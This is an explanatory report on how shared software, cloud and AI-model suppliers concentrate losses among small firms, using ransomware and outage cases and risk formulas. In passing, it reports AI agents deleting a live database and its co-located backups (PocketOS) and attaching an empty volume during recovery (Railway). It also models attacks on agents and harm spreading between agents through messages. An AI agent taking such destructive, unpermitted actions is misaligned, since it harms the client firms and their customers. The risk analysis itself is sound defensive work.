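A business can lose the use of its tills because of a software company it has no contract with. Kaseya sells VSA, a program for managing computers remotely. Many VSA users are managed service providers, IT firms that look after other businesses' computers. In July 2021, the REvil ransomware gang used VSA to send out ransomware disguised as an update. The ransomware spread through the IT firms to the businesses they served (Fortune, 2021).

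Kaseya's chief executive said fewer than 40 customers were directly affected, according to The Record's *Supermarket chain Coop closes 800 stores following Kaseya ransomware attack*. The attack affected between 800 and 1,500 businesses worldwide, according to *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*, an entry by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. That is an average of at least 20 businesses for each directly affected customer. The victims included eleven schools in New Zealand.

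Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, lost its cash registers and self-service tills on a Friday afternoon. All but five of its more than 800 shops were still closed on Saturday. Coop blamed one of its suppliers. A car dealer can write an order on paper, but a supermarket has almost no manual alternative when it can't look up prices or take payments.

Coop, a large company, hoped to reopen shops by Sunday. A single shop that relies on an outside IT firm would have to wait while that firm repaired other clients' computers, and perhaps the firm's own. An agent's faulty update could travel through the same connections.

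### Workers, buyers and suppliers

Some of the client firm's loss falls on its staff. Many car salespeople earn commission, and when a cyberattack disrupted the software that dealerships used, dealers had trouble tracking who had sold what. A salesperson at a Ford dealership in South Carolina expected the outage to affect payroll, according to CNN's *‘I can’t get paid.’ Cyberattack affecting car dealerships brings chaos for sellers*.

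AutoNation guaranteed the pay of its commission-based staff. One-time costs, mostly this guarantee, made up $0.79 of the $1.55 per share that the company lost. The guarantee moved the loss from the workers to the company, which could afford it. Many of the medical practices that couldn't make payroll presumably couldn't offer such a guarantee. The pizzeria's workers lost most or all of the $90 in tips.

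Customers can lose more than the firm does, and estimates of lost dealer or practice revenue don't include the harm to them. A rental office that can't find a booking may lose $100 of margin, while the family at the counter misses a flight or loses a hotel night. In the second survey of medical practices, 25% of respondents said patients still had difficulty getting prescriptions filled. One respondent to the first survey described a patient whose disease flared badly after she went two months without a drug she couldn't afford to buy for cash.

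Economists have measured how a different attack affected business customers. On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, through accounting software that firms in Ukraine used for their tax reports. It spread through the Ukrainian branches of international companies and halted much of their work worldwide. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and followed 233 firms that bought from those companies.

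The study compares each of these buyers with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that didn't buy from the companies hit. For example, one maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk and a similar one ships with a competitor. If both had the same trend in profits before the attack, the competitor's buyer shows roughly what would have happened to Maersk's buyer without it. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

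$$\beta = (Y_{\text{buyer, after}} - Y_{\text{buyer, before}}) - (Y_{\text{other, after}} - Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

Profitability here is a firm's operating profit divided by its assets. The main sample contains 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the attack, the profitability of the buyers and the other firms moved in parallel. Afterwards, the buyers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the others, about a quarter of the typical level.

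Buyers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. On this measure, a small rental office is in the worst position, because it has only one booking system and can't move Saturday's reservations to another. Its customers are better off, since they can usually go to another rental desk, unless that desk uses the same vendor.

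Credit kept the damage from spreading further. The buyers drew more on their existing bank credit lines and paid higher interest, but they didn't cut jobs or investment. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the suppliers of the companies hit, or on the buyers' own business customers. The buyers were large firms in good economic times, though. Even in the smallest of the study's four size groups, the median buyer had assets of $444 million. In the second survey, one medical practice was borrowing at 14% and others couldn't pay for supplies, so an outage that hits many small client firms could hurt their suppliers too, even though the study found no such effect on suppliers to companies like Maersk.

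The study's best-known result is that the buyers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion lost by the companies hit. Crosignani and colleagues repeat the fourfold ratio in the 2023 journal version, but it isn't solid enough to use for estimating customers' losses from a vendor's. The paper's summary statistics imply that the buyers had about $9 trillion in assets, and 1.3% of that would be well over $100 billion. Taking 1.3% of the buyers' profits instead gives $7.3 billion.

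The paper calls its figure conservative, which is certainly true if the main estimate applies equally to the largest firms. It may not, because the estimate is an average that gives small and large buyers equal weight. The evidence that buyers lost profits, and that those with few alternatives lost the most, is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

Within six months, the buyers had also formed 13% to 15% more new supplier relationships in the affected industries than comparable firms had, and in the following year they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed. A vendor's client firms may find it harder to switch. The owner of Gumbo Social felt "too in bed" with Square to do so quickly.

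### What attacks add that agent errors usually don't

The CDK, Change Healthcare, Kaseya and NotPetya incidents were all attacks, and some of the losses arose because there was an attacker. CDK was attacked again while it was responding to the first attack. A vendor in that position can't simply switch everything back on, because the intruders may still be inside or may have left a way to return.

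Precautions also stop systems that still work. According to IBM, Kaseya shut down its cloud service as well as telling customers to switch off their own copies of VSA, even though the attack had come through the customers' copies. After an agent's error, the vendor can cancel the agent's passwords and start repairs, because the agent, unlike an attacker, isn't trying to get back in. The vendor still has to find out everything the agent changed, which may take a while if the agent's report is wrong.

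Ransomware gangs also want recovery to fail, since a victim with good backups has little reason to pay, so they often search for backups and destroy them before revealing themselves. An agent that deletes data by mistake is not trying to prevent recovery. It can delete backups that share a password or a storage volume with the live data, as at PocketOS, but it is unlikely to delete every copy. A backup in a separate account should usually survive.

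Negotiating with ransomware attackers can add weeks to a recovery. The group that attacked CDK demanded tens of millions of dollars, and REvil, which attacked Kaseya, asked for $70 million for a key that would unlock all its victims' files. On July 23, three weeks after the attack, Kaseya announced that it had such a key. When an AI agent deletes a database, there is no key to buy, and any data that wasn't backed up is lost.

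Data theft causes further losses. CDK notified the Maine authorities of a breach that potentially affected 36 residents, who received letters dated September 20, three months after the attack. An agent that deletes data doesn't normally cause such letters to be sent, but one that publishes a password could.

For these reasons, the length of a ransomware outage is a poor guide to D after an agent's error. Ransomware outages are a better guide to the other inputs, because a dealer's ability to write orders by hand and a buyer's willingness to come back don't depend on what stopped the software.

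An agent's error could require even more rework than ransomware, because staff may have to check every booking for unnoticed mistakes. If the rental office is down for only one day but needs 200 hours to check and correct three months of bookings, it loses $900 in margin and $6,000 in wages. The total is $6,900, compared with $3,900 for the three-day outage. If 500 client firms lose $6,900 each, the combined loss is $3.45 million.

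## How many firms depend on the same suppliers

A rental office that contracts with one software vendor can lose its software because of a company it has never heard of. The vendor PocketOS kept its programs and database on Railway's servers, and Railway rents part of its capacity from the cloud companies Google and AWS. PocketOS's programmers used the coding tool Cursor with a model from Anthropic. An office that paid only PocketOS therefore depended on companies at five layers: software vendor, hosting provider, cloud company, model provider and coding-tool maker.

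If the vendor, the hosting provider or the cloud company goes down, the clerk usually can't open the bookings. If Cursor or Anthropic has an outage, the vendor's programmers lose a tool for the day, but the bookings stay available unless the product relies on an agent. The main danger from the model and the coding tool is a wrong command or faulty code, which can do harm while every service is running normally.

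Small risks at several layers add up. Suppose the vendor, the hosting provider and the cloud company each work 99.9% of the time, and their failures never overlap. Each is down for almost nine hours a year, so the office loses about 26 hours, two thirds of them because of companies it has no contract with.

### The effective number of suppliers

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Its inverse is the effective number of suppliers:

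$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H}$$

Here s is each supplier's share, written as a fraction. If shares are measured by number of firms, H is also the chance that two firms picked at random use the same supplier.

In an invented example, 1,000 rental offices use five vendors, with shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. The effective number of vendors is 1 divided by the index, or about 3.1. If the five vendors had equal shares, the index would be 0.2 and the effective number would be 5.

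Suppose the smallest vendor closes and ten tiny ones take over its clients. The trade then has 14 vendors instead of five, but the effective number rises only from 3.08 to 3.10, so a long list of competitors can be misleading.

The index also shows how many offices are affected, on average, when an office's vendor fails. The average vendor in the five-vendor trade has 200 clients, but half of the offices use the vendor that has 500, so the average office uses a system that serves 1,000 × 0.325 = 325 offices. As with a vendor's databases, concentration can make the worst years worse without making the average year worse.

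### Software for one trade

Dealer software is the clearest example of concentration within a trade. CDK served almost 15,000 dealerships, and Fortune describes it as one of the few companies that provide dealers' main systems, along with Reynolds & Reynolds and Dealertrack. Quartz reported that CDK's 2024 outage left about half of US dealerships struggling, which gives a rough idea of its market share. The client count doesn't measure that share, partly because it may include dealers who used only CDK's side services.

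Knowing one vendor's market share is enough to set limits on the index. If CDK has half the market, its squared share adds 0.25. The other half adds almost nothing if it is divided among hundreds of tiny vendors, and another 0.25 if a single rival holds it all. The effective number of vendors is therefore between 2 and 4. If Reynolds & Reynolds and Dealertrack split the other half evenly, it is about 2.7.

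Figures for the share of firms that each vendor serves are hard to find for medical claims, restaurant tills and fitness booking. Revenue shares would be a poor substitute, because one restaurant chain can outweigh hundreds of cafes. A vendor that handles 10% of a trade's payments could easily serve half of its small businesses. Car rental has at least four vendors (PocketOS, Rentsyst, RentProg and Rentlysoft), but it is hard to tell from the number of vendors how concentrated the market is.

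### Cloud companies

Trout and colleagues write that AWS, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud services on which agents run. They took the figure from a Statista chart of the whole cloud market, so it doesn't describe agents in particular. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that tracks business spending on cloud infrastructure, reports a similar share. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three companies' combined share at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier.

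The newest shares, for the third quarter of 2026, are 26% for AWS, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% of a $168 billion market (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three a combined 67% for the quarter before, probably because the two totals include different things. A real drop of six points in three months is much less likely. Estimates also vary between analysts. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gives Google 11%, compared with Synergy's 13%.

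With the 2026 shares, the three largest companies contribute 0.129 to the index, and all the smaller ones together add less than 0.01. The effective number of companies is a little over 7, so this market looks far less concentrated than dealer software.

An effective number of about 7 is too optimistic for a rental vendor in Ohio. The list includes Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, which few American vendors would consider. It also includes companies like CoreWeave and Anthropic, which are growing because of demand for AI and are not obvious places to keep a bookings database. If the vendor would realistically choose only among the three largest, and similar vendors divide in the same proportions, the effective number is 2.9, so the real figure for such vendors is probably closer to 3 than to 7.

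Cloud services ran 36% of all computing workloads in 2025, and another 36% ran on companies' own premises, according to an Omdia analyst in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. So the three companies' 60% share of cloud spending doesn't mean they run 60% of the world's business software. Vertical SaaS probably depends on them more than business software in general does, since a vendor has to run it on internet-connected servers, and renting those is usually easier than building a data center.

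### Model providers and coding tools

The figure of over 80% of AI deployments relying on three model providers comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) lists the shares as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, or 88% in total.

Menlo's shares of "deployments" approximate dollars spent on models in live products, rather than the number of deployments. In its survey, about 500 decision-makers at US enterprises reported how much of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use, then compared the results with published financial figures. A bank with one enormous chatbot could therefore outweigh a thousand small vendors with one agent each. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*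 (2025) notes that Menlo has also invested substantially in Anthropic, which is a reason to be careful with a ranking that puts Anthropic first.

Another investor's survey puts a different company first. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The survey covered 100 chief information officers from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of very large companies. For 2026, they expected OpenAI to have 53% and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The two surveys differ widely on who leads, but in both, three companies have nearly 90% of the market.

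In a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. These shares add up to about 140%, so at least about 40% of the companies must have used both. Because the shares overlap, they can't be used in a Herfindahl index. They also don't show whether a company could replace one provider with the other, since it might use OpenAI for customer e-mails and Anthropic for code.

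The headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a more recent and even higher figure, but it covers only startup revenue, so it leaves out Google. Trout and colleagues also cite *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, but counting products gives an agent with ten million users the same weight as one with ten thousand.

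Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the market for the models behind coding tools and OpenAI has 21%. Two vendors with different coding tools may be using the same model. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several providers, so two vendors that both use it may be using different models.

The table gives the effective number for each set of shares. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the part of the market that the sources don't break down, assuming no unlisted company is larger than the smallest listed one.

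| Market | What the shares count | Source | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dealer software | Dealerships (rough) | Quartz | 50% | 2 to 4 |
| Cloud services, worldwide | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas | 26% | About 7 |
| AI models | Use in live products, weighted to approximate spending, 2025 | Tully and colleagues | 40% | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| AI models, very large companies | Spending expected for 2026 | EMARKETER | 53% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
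| AI models for coding | Market share, 2025 | Tully and colleagues | 54% | 2.6 to 3.0 |

The figures for models may go out of date quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Google's tripled from 7% to 21%. The leaders can evidently change places within two years, although the market could stay just as concentrated.

### Small firms barely appear in the data

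These numbers all describe large companies much better than small ones. The surveys covered enterprises, and the cloud figures measure total spending, so one company that spends $10 million a year has the same weight as 1,000 small vendors that spend $10,000 each. If small vendors prefer a different cloud company or model provider, the published shares would hardly show it.

The most useful figure would be the number of small client firms that stop working if a given company fails. Calculating it would require each vendor's list of suppliers and number of clients. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks even the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three model providers, or on the same two or three cloud companies.

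An effective number also describes the market, not the individual firm. Even if dealers or rental offices as a group have seven effective suppliers at some layer, a typical office has one vendor, which probably has one hosting provider. A large company can pay to keep a second supplier ready, but a vendor with ten programmers often can't.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS groups its data centers into regions, and the most popular region is in Northern Virginia. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, programs could no longer find the address of that region's DynamoDB database service. Most AWS services there had trouble as a result, according to InfoQ (2025).

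AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's addresses up to date, so that the work continues if one copy fails. One copy ran unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted that list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it. The cause was a defect in conventional automation, not an AI agent's error.

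AWS restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that starts new virtual servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of its physical machines. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many machines at once that it stopped making progress. Later, delays in the network settings for new servers caused health checks to remove working equipment from service.

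Virtual servers that were already running stayed up. Suppose a rental vendor in Northern Virginia kept its bookings in DynamoDB. It would have lost access to them shortly before 3 am local time. Another vendor there that used its own database, on servers that ran all night, might have noticed nothing unless it needed more servers for the Monday morning rush. Both vendors would count as AWS clients in any market-share figure.

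The outage also kept some customers in other regions from signing in to AWS's control panel for about an hour and a half. Some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia. So a vendor running its software in Oregon or Ireland could still have depended on Virginia without knowing it.

AWS's 26% share is a poor estimate of how many firms an AWS outage would stop. Most faults affect only one region or service, so they stop fewer firms than the share suggests. However, hidden links between regions can spread a fault to more firms, and some vendors depend on AWS indirectly, through companies that rent from it and sell to them under their own names.

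### Railway's outage of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, 25 days after the PocketOS deletion, Railway went down for about eight hours. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in Railway's *Incident Report* that Google Cloud had wrongly suspended the company's main account in an automated action that affected many accounts, and that Google had not contacted the clients beforehand. This is Railway's version, published before Google had finished its own review. No source attributes the suspension to an AI agent.

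Google restored Railway's access to the account within about ten minutes, but the servers, disks and network connections each needed a separate recovery. The disks took until 23:54 UTC, an hour and a half after the suspension, and the network took until about 01:30. Railway then had to bring its clients' programs back gradually to avoid overloading its own systems.

Every program Railway hosted depended on Google Cloud, though its clients had reason to think otherwise. Railway ran their programs on Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, with redundant connections between the three. But the servers that direct visitors to the right program got their routing information from software hosted on Google Cloud. Their saved copies of that information began to expire about 15 minutes after the suspension. At the worst point, every program in every region was unreachable, including those still running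 normally on AWS and Railway's own machines.

If Railway had divided its clients' programs equally among Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, the Herfindahl index would have given an effective number of 3 hosts. But the effective number for this failure was 1, because the programs on all three depended on Railway's Google account. Railway had tested its routing software against the loss of several machines, but evidently not against the loss of the whole account. To remove this dependency, it is now spreading its database across AWS and its own hardware, and it plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry clients' traffic.

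Some of Railway's clients depend on another shared supplier, GitHub, to log in. During the recovery, a sudden rush of requests led GitHub to limit Railway's access, so some clients couldn't log in even after Railway's systems had started working again.

Vendors on Railway couldn't easily move elsewhere during the outage. Railway's control panel and programming interface were both offline, so vendors couldn't reach their database backups (InfoQ, 2026). In February, Railway had admitted to "tightly coupled systems with a large blast radius", meaning that one fault could harm many systems and firms. A vendor that had learned from the PocketOS case to make daily backups, but kept them all at Railway, would still have been unable to reach them.

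At least one small client had trouble for much longer than eight hours. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a website owner reported that Railway's own AI agent had attached an empty storage volume during attempts at recovery. The database was still down seven days after the outage. Railway's staff then found that the data was still on the original volume, but that the outage had damaged the log the database needs to start. They advised making a backup before the repair, but the client's cheap plan didn't include backups, and the suggested repair command didn't work.

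One support thread is too little evidence to judge how common such delays were. Still, the eight hours in Railway's report are the length of the platform outage, and a client firm has to wait until its own vendor's database works again, which may take longer.

### What the shares leave out

Market share normally counts only the customers of a vendor's main product, so it misses firms that depend on the vendor's smaller services. Open Road's 19 dealerships would count as Reynolds & Reynolds clients in any table of dealer software, but they couldn't deliver new cars during CDK's outage because they used CDK's link to the state registration offices. If many other Reynolds & Reynolds clients used the same link, CDK's market share would greatly understate how many dealers its outage could stop from delivering cars.

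Different suppliers can also depend on the same company. Suppose four hosting providers each serve a quarter of all rental vendors, so the effective number of providers is 4. If three of the four run on Google Cloud and the other on AWS, the shares at the cloud layer are 75% and 25%, and the effective number there is 1.6. If a vendor picks two of the hosting providers at random so that it has a backup, there is a 50% chance that both run on Google Cloud, and a single Google Cloud failure could then take down both.

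A vendor can also depend on one company for both its cloud servers and its AI model. Google, for example, has 16% of cloud spending and 21% of model use in these estimates. A problem with the vendor's account or billing with Google could cut off both at once, although a table for each layer would list them as separate risks.

Finally, a large number of suppliers only helps during an outage if a vendor can switch in time. As a rough rule,

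$$\text{downtime} = \min(D, W)$$

where D is how long the supplier's outage lasts and W is how long the vendor needs to switch to another supplier. A vendor that needs a week to move its database would have been down for all eight hours of Railway's outage, no matter how many competing hosts there were. With a tested copy of its system at another company, ready to take over in 30 minutes, it would have been down for half an hour.

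W differs a lot between the layers. An office probably needs weeks to change its vertical SaaS vendor, because it has to move its records and retrain its staff. A vendor can sometimes change models in minutes, because the model usually doesn't hold the client firms' records. Trout and colleagues write that most developers of AI applications keep a second model provider ready, though they give no figures. If that is right, an outage at a model provider is less dangerous than one would expect from its market share, even though models are more concentrated than cloud services. But a second provider only helps when the first is unavailable, and can't restore a database that an agent deleted while the first was working.

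## How shared dependence changes the size of the worst losses

Suppose 1,000 small firms each have a 1% chance each year of losing their software to a serious failure. On average, ten firms lose it per year, whether each firm runs its own server or they all rent from one vendor. The two arrangements differ in how far the number can be from that average in a single year.

### The same average, very different years

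The standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one year's number of failures and the average. If 1,000 firms have separate servers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3. Most years have between 7 and 13 failures, and a year with 20 or more comes about once in 300 years.

With one shared vendor, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99. No year matches the average, because in 99 years out of 100 no firm loses anything, and in the other year all 1,000 do. With ten independent vendors serving 100 firms each, the standard deviation falls in between, at about 31. In nearly one year in ten, at least one of these vendors fails and causes losses at all 100 of its clients.

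One formula covers all three cases:

$$\text{Var} = N\,p\,(1-p)\,[\,1 + (N-1)\,\rho\,]$$

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. N is the number of firms and p is each firm's chance of a failure in a year. ρ is the average correlation between the failures of two different firms, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always happen together. With ten equal vendors, two firms picked at random share a vendor 9.9% of the time, so ρ is 0.099.

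Because (N − 1) multiplies ρ, even a weak correlation matters when there are many firms. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation for the 1,000 firms rises from about 3 to about 10. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by looking at two firms.

If each firm depends on one vendor and the vendors fail independently, the effective number of vendors from the previous section is enough to calculate the spread:

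$$\text{standard deviation} = N\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

US dealer software has an effective number of vendors between 2 and 4. At the same 1% risk, that gives a standard deviation of 50 to 70 dealers per 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many effective vendors.

Expected shortfall measures the worst losses more directly than the standard deviation, which reflects unusually good years as well as bad ones. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. This average is about 19 firms with separate servers, about 144 with ten independent vendors, and all 1,000 with one vendor.

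A common alternative is value at risk, the loss that only 1% of years exceed. It can miss a shared failure completely. If the single vendor fails in 0.9% of years, more than 99% of years pass without a loss, so the value at risk is zero, but the expected shortfall is 900 firms.

### A shock common to all the vendors

If ten vendors each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail that year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But vendors may share a hosting provider or an AI model. Suppose each vendor still has a 1% chance of failing, but 0.1 percentage points of that come from a single shock that brings down all ten. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is then almost exactly 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years on average.

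As in the earlier example with 100 vendors, a vendor's own record wouldn't show the difference, because there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without the common shock.

| Arrangement for 1,000 firms | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Average in the worst 1% of years | Chance that all fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | 10 | 3 | 19 | Practically zero |
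| Ten independent vendors | 10 | 31 | 144 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Ten vendors with a common shock | 10 | 43 | 226 | 0.1% |
| One vendor | 10 | 99 | 1,000 | 1% |

The common shock's effect looks modest when measured by the standard deviation and fairly serious in the worst 1% of years. In the worst 0.1% of years, the shock raises the average loss from about 212 firms to all 1,000. Two analysts using the same model could therefore disagree about whether the shock matters simply because one considers more extreme losses.

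The vendors can't remove this risk by improving their own work. If all ten eliminated every fault of their own, the average loss would fall from ten firms a year to one, but the chance of losing all 1,000 at once would still be 0.1%.

### When renting is safer on average

In these examples, the vendor and the small firm's server are equally likely to fail, although in practice the firm's server probably fails more often. The main objection to worrying about shared vendors is that they prevent more failures than they cause.

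Suppose each of 1,000 firms runs its own server with a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, while the vendor's chance is 1%. Moving all the firms to the vendor reduces the average number affected from 50 a year to 10. In the worst 1% of years, the average number affected rises from about 69 to 1,000. Both the objection and the worry are correct, because one concerns the average over all years and the other concerns the worst years.

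To keep the worst-1% average at 69 firms, the vendor could fail in at most 0.069% of years, or about once in 1,450, which would make it 72 times as reliable as the office server. If the vendor's yearly failure rate is between 0.069% and 5%, as it probably is for most real vendors, renting lowers the average loss but raises the worst-1% average.

Renting is still clearly better for a single firm. If a failure costs the firm $3,900, as in the earlier three-day example, renting cuts its expected loss from $195 a year to $39. Its worst loss doesn't change just because 999 others are down too. The larger worst loss falls mainly on whoever has to deal with all the firms at once, such as the vendor's support staff or an insurer.

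But a joint failure can also cost each firm more than a solitary one would. Repairs take longer when 1,000 clients are waiting, and the next rental desk a stranded customer tries may use the same software. That could help the firm if the customer comes back later, but the customer then bears more of the harm. On the numbers above, renting is worse on average only if a joint failure costs each firm more than five times as much as a solitary one.

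Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) studied this trade-off for ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, in *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*. They modeled 20 financial firms that either run a critical service themselves or move it to one of five cloud companies. Each hour, a working system has a fixed chance of going down and a broken one has a fixed chance of coming back. These chances are 0.18% and 78% for the firms' own systems, and 0.056% and 24% for the cloud companies, so cloud outages are rarer but last longer.

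At these rates, each firm is down about 0.23% of the time, or 20 hours a year, whether it runs its own systems or relies on a cloud company. But if all 20 firms ran their own systems, at least three would be down at the same time for only about seven minutes a year. With cloud companies that each serve four firms, that rises to about 100 hours a year, because an outage at any one of them takes down four firms at once.

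The exact ratio isn't reliable. Asensio and colleagues had no outage data for the firms, so they used data from clearing houses instead. They took their cloud rates from Google Cloud's reports for 2016–2020 and left out observations with no outages, which makes the cloud look worse. They also assumed that firms' own systems fail independently, although a widespread attack could hit many at once. They note that this assumption overstates the risk that cloud companies add.

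The finding about repair probably carries over better. Where only long outages do serious harm, fixing outages faster helps more than having fewer of them. In the model, about 15% of cloud outages last eight hours or more. Halving the number of outages halves the number of these long ones, but doubling the hourly chance of repair to 48% cuts their share to 1%.

VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* describes the same trade-off for finance as a whole, with more stability in the short and medium term but a greater likelihood of catastrophic events.

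### Probability, severity and blast radius

The calculations so far count firms and treat every failure as equally bad. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add the size of the harm and apply the mathematics to AI agents in particular. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount owed. For an agent, it becomes

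$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

The probability is the chance that the agent takes at least one harmful action during a task. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and a task has n steps, this probability is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 0.4% per step, a 12-step task has a 4.7% chance of including a harmful action. Letting an agent work longer between human checks therefore raises the risk, even if the chance of harm per step stays the same.

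Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the chance that someone detects it in time and can repair it. Blast radius is how much the agent can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. For a vendor, the client firm is a natural unit of blast radius. If an error has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost each of 500 client firms $3,900, the expected harm is $19,500 a year.

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the three quantities don't move together. Suppose nine in ten of a vendor's failures reach 50 firms and cost each firm $1,000, while the tenth reaches 500 firms and costs each firm $10,000. The average failure reaches 95 firms, and the average cost per firm is $1,900. Multiplying these gives a loss of about $180,000 per failure. The true average is $545,000, about three times as much, because the failure that reaches the most firms also costs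 each firm the most.

An attack makes an agent's harmful actions more likely, widens its reach and makes repair harder, all at once. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", a term from banking. In their simulation of customer-service agents, multiplying the averages of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks affect only 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

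A vendor can have wrong-way risk without an attacker. At PocketOS, the permission that increased the damage also made recovery harder, because the backups were in the same volume as the live data. A loss estimate that treated the token's reach and the quality of the backups as independent would have been too low.

### A floor that more vendors can't lower

In their second chapter, Nagaraj and Lee turn from one agent to many built on the same AI model. The harm from each agent has two parts. One arises independently for each agent. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad update to the model, that hits all the agents with probability c and adds M to the harm from each.

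As the number of agents grows, the independent parts average out. The common part doesn't, so the expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor:

$$\text{floor} = \frac{M \times c}{\alpha} + \mu$$

Here α is the share of cases counted as the worst, for example 0.01 for the worst 1%, and μ is the average harm from the independent part. The formula holds if c is no larger than α. It divides by α because all the common shocks fall within the worst cases and make up a share c/α of them.

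The formula also gives a floor for the earlier vendor example if each vendor is treated as one agent. The common shock has a probability of 0.1%, each vendor's own faults add 0.9%, and a failure counts as one unit of harm. The floor for the average number of firms affected in the worst 1% of years is 0.001/0.01 + 0.009 = 0.109, or 109 of every 1,000 firms. Dividing the clients among hundreds of vendors could lower that average from 226 toward 109, but not below it. Without the common shock, it could keep falling toward the overall average of 10.

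Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the result with larger numbers. If a common shock has a 3% chance of occurring and the average independent harm is 0.15, the floor for the worst 5% of cases is 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18. Their simulation of 2,048 agents gives 0.752. This confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real agents behave this way, because the simulation uses the same assumptions as the formula. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters for illustration.

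The most important assumption is that the shock reaches every agent. A new version of a model might lead agents to run destructive commands at one vendor and have no effect at another whose agents can't delete anything. If the shock harms only a fifth of vendors, the common part of the floor is a fifth as large.

They prove a stronger result for harmful actions that are irreversible and that review can't stop beforehand. Detecting such an action afterwards doesn't lower the floor. Only removing the agent's ability to take the action or reducing the share of agents that the common shock can reach lowers it. They acknowledge that the result weakens if a reviewer can block some of the actions.

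One of the theory's examples of an irreversible action is deleting a live database, but this example fits vendors least well. Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the vendor's and hosting provider's backups, as the PocketOS recovery showed, and both companies can change how they keep those backups. Restoring the data could not undo the disruption at the rental counters that Saturday, though.

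### When a fault spreads from agent to agent

A common shock hits many agents from outside. Harm can also pass from one agent to the next, for example if they share passwords or read each other's files. Nagaraj and Lee describe this spread with the branching ratio, the average number of additional agents to which each affected agent passes the harm.

If each agent can reach 20 others and has a 4% chance of affecting each one, the branching ratio is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. A fault then dies out after affecting about five agents on average. If the chance rises from 4% to 6%, the ratio is 1.2, and the fault can spread through a large part of the whole group. When it does, the affected share S satisfies

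$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

where β is the branching ratio. At 1.2 the share is 31%, and at 2 it is 80%. The important threshold is 1. Below it, an outbreak stays about the same size however many agents there are. Above it, a large outbreak grows with the group.

Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place. With a ratio of 2 and four equal groups, it can reach about 20% of the agents instead of 80%. The isolation has to cover every path, because agents that can't touch each other's systems may still be able to send each other instructions. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and messages between agents add 0.4, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 where a large outbreak becomes possible. Adding the two assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the fault through both technical access and messages, which won't always be true.

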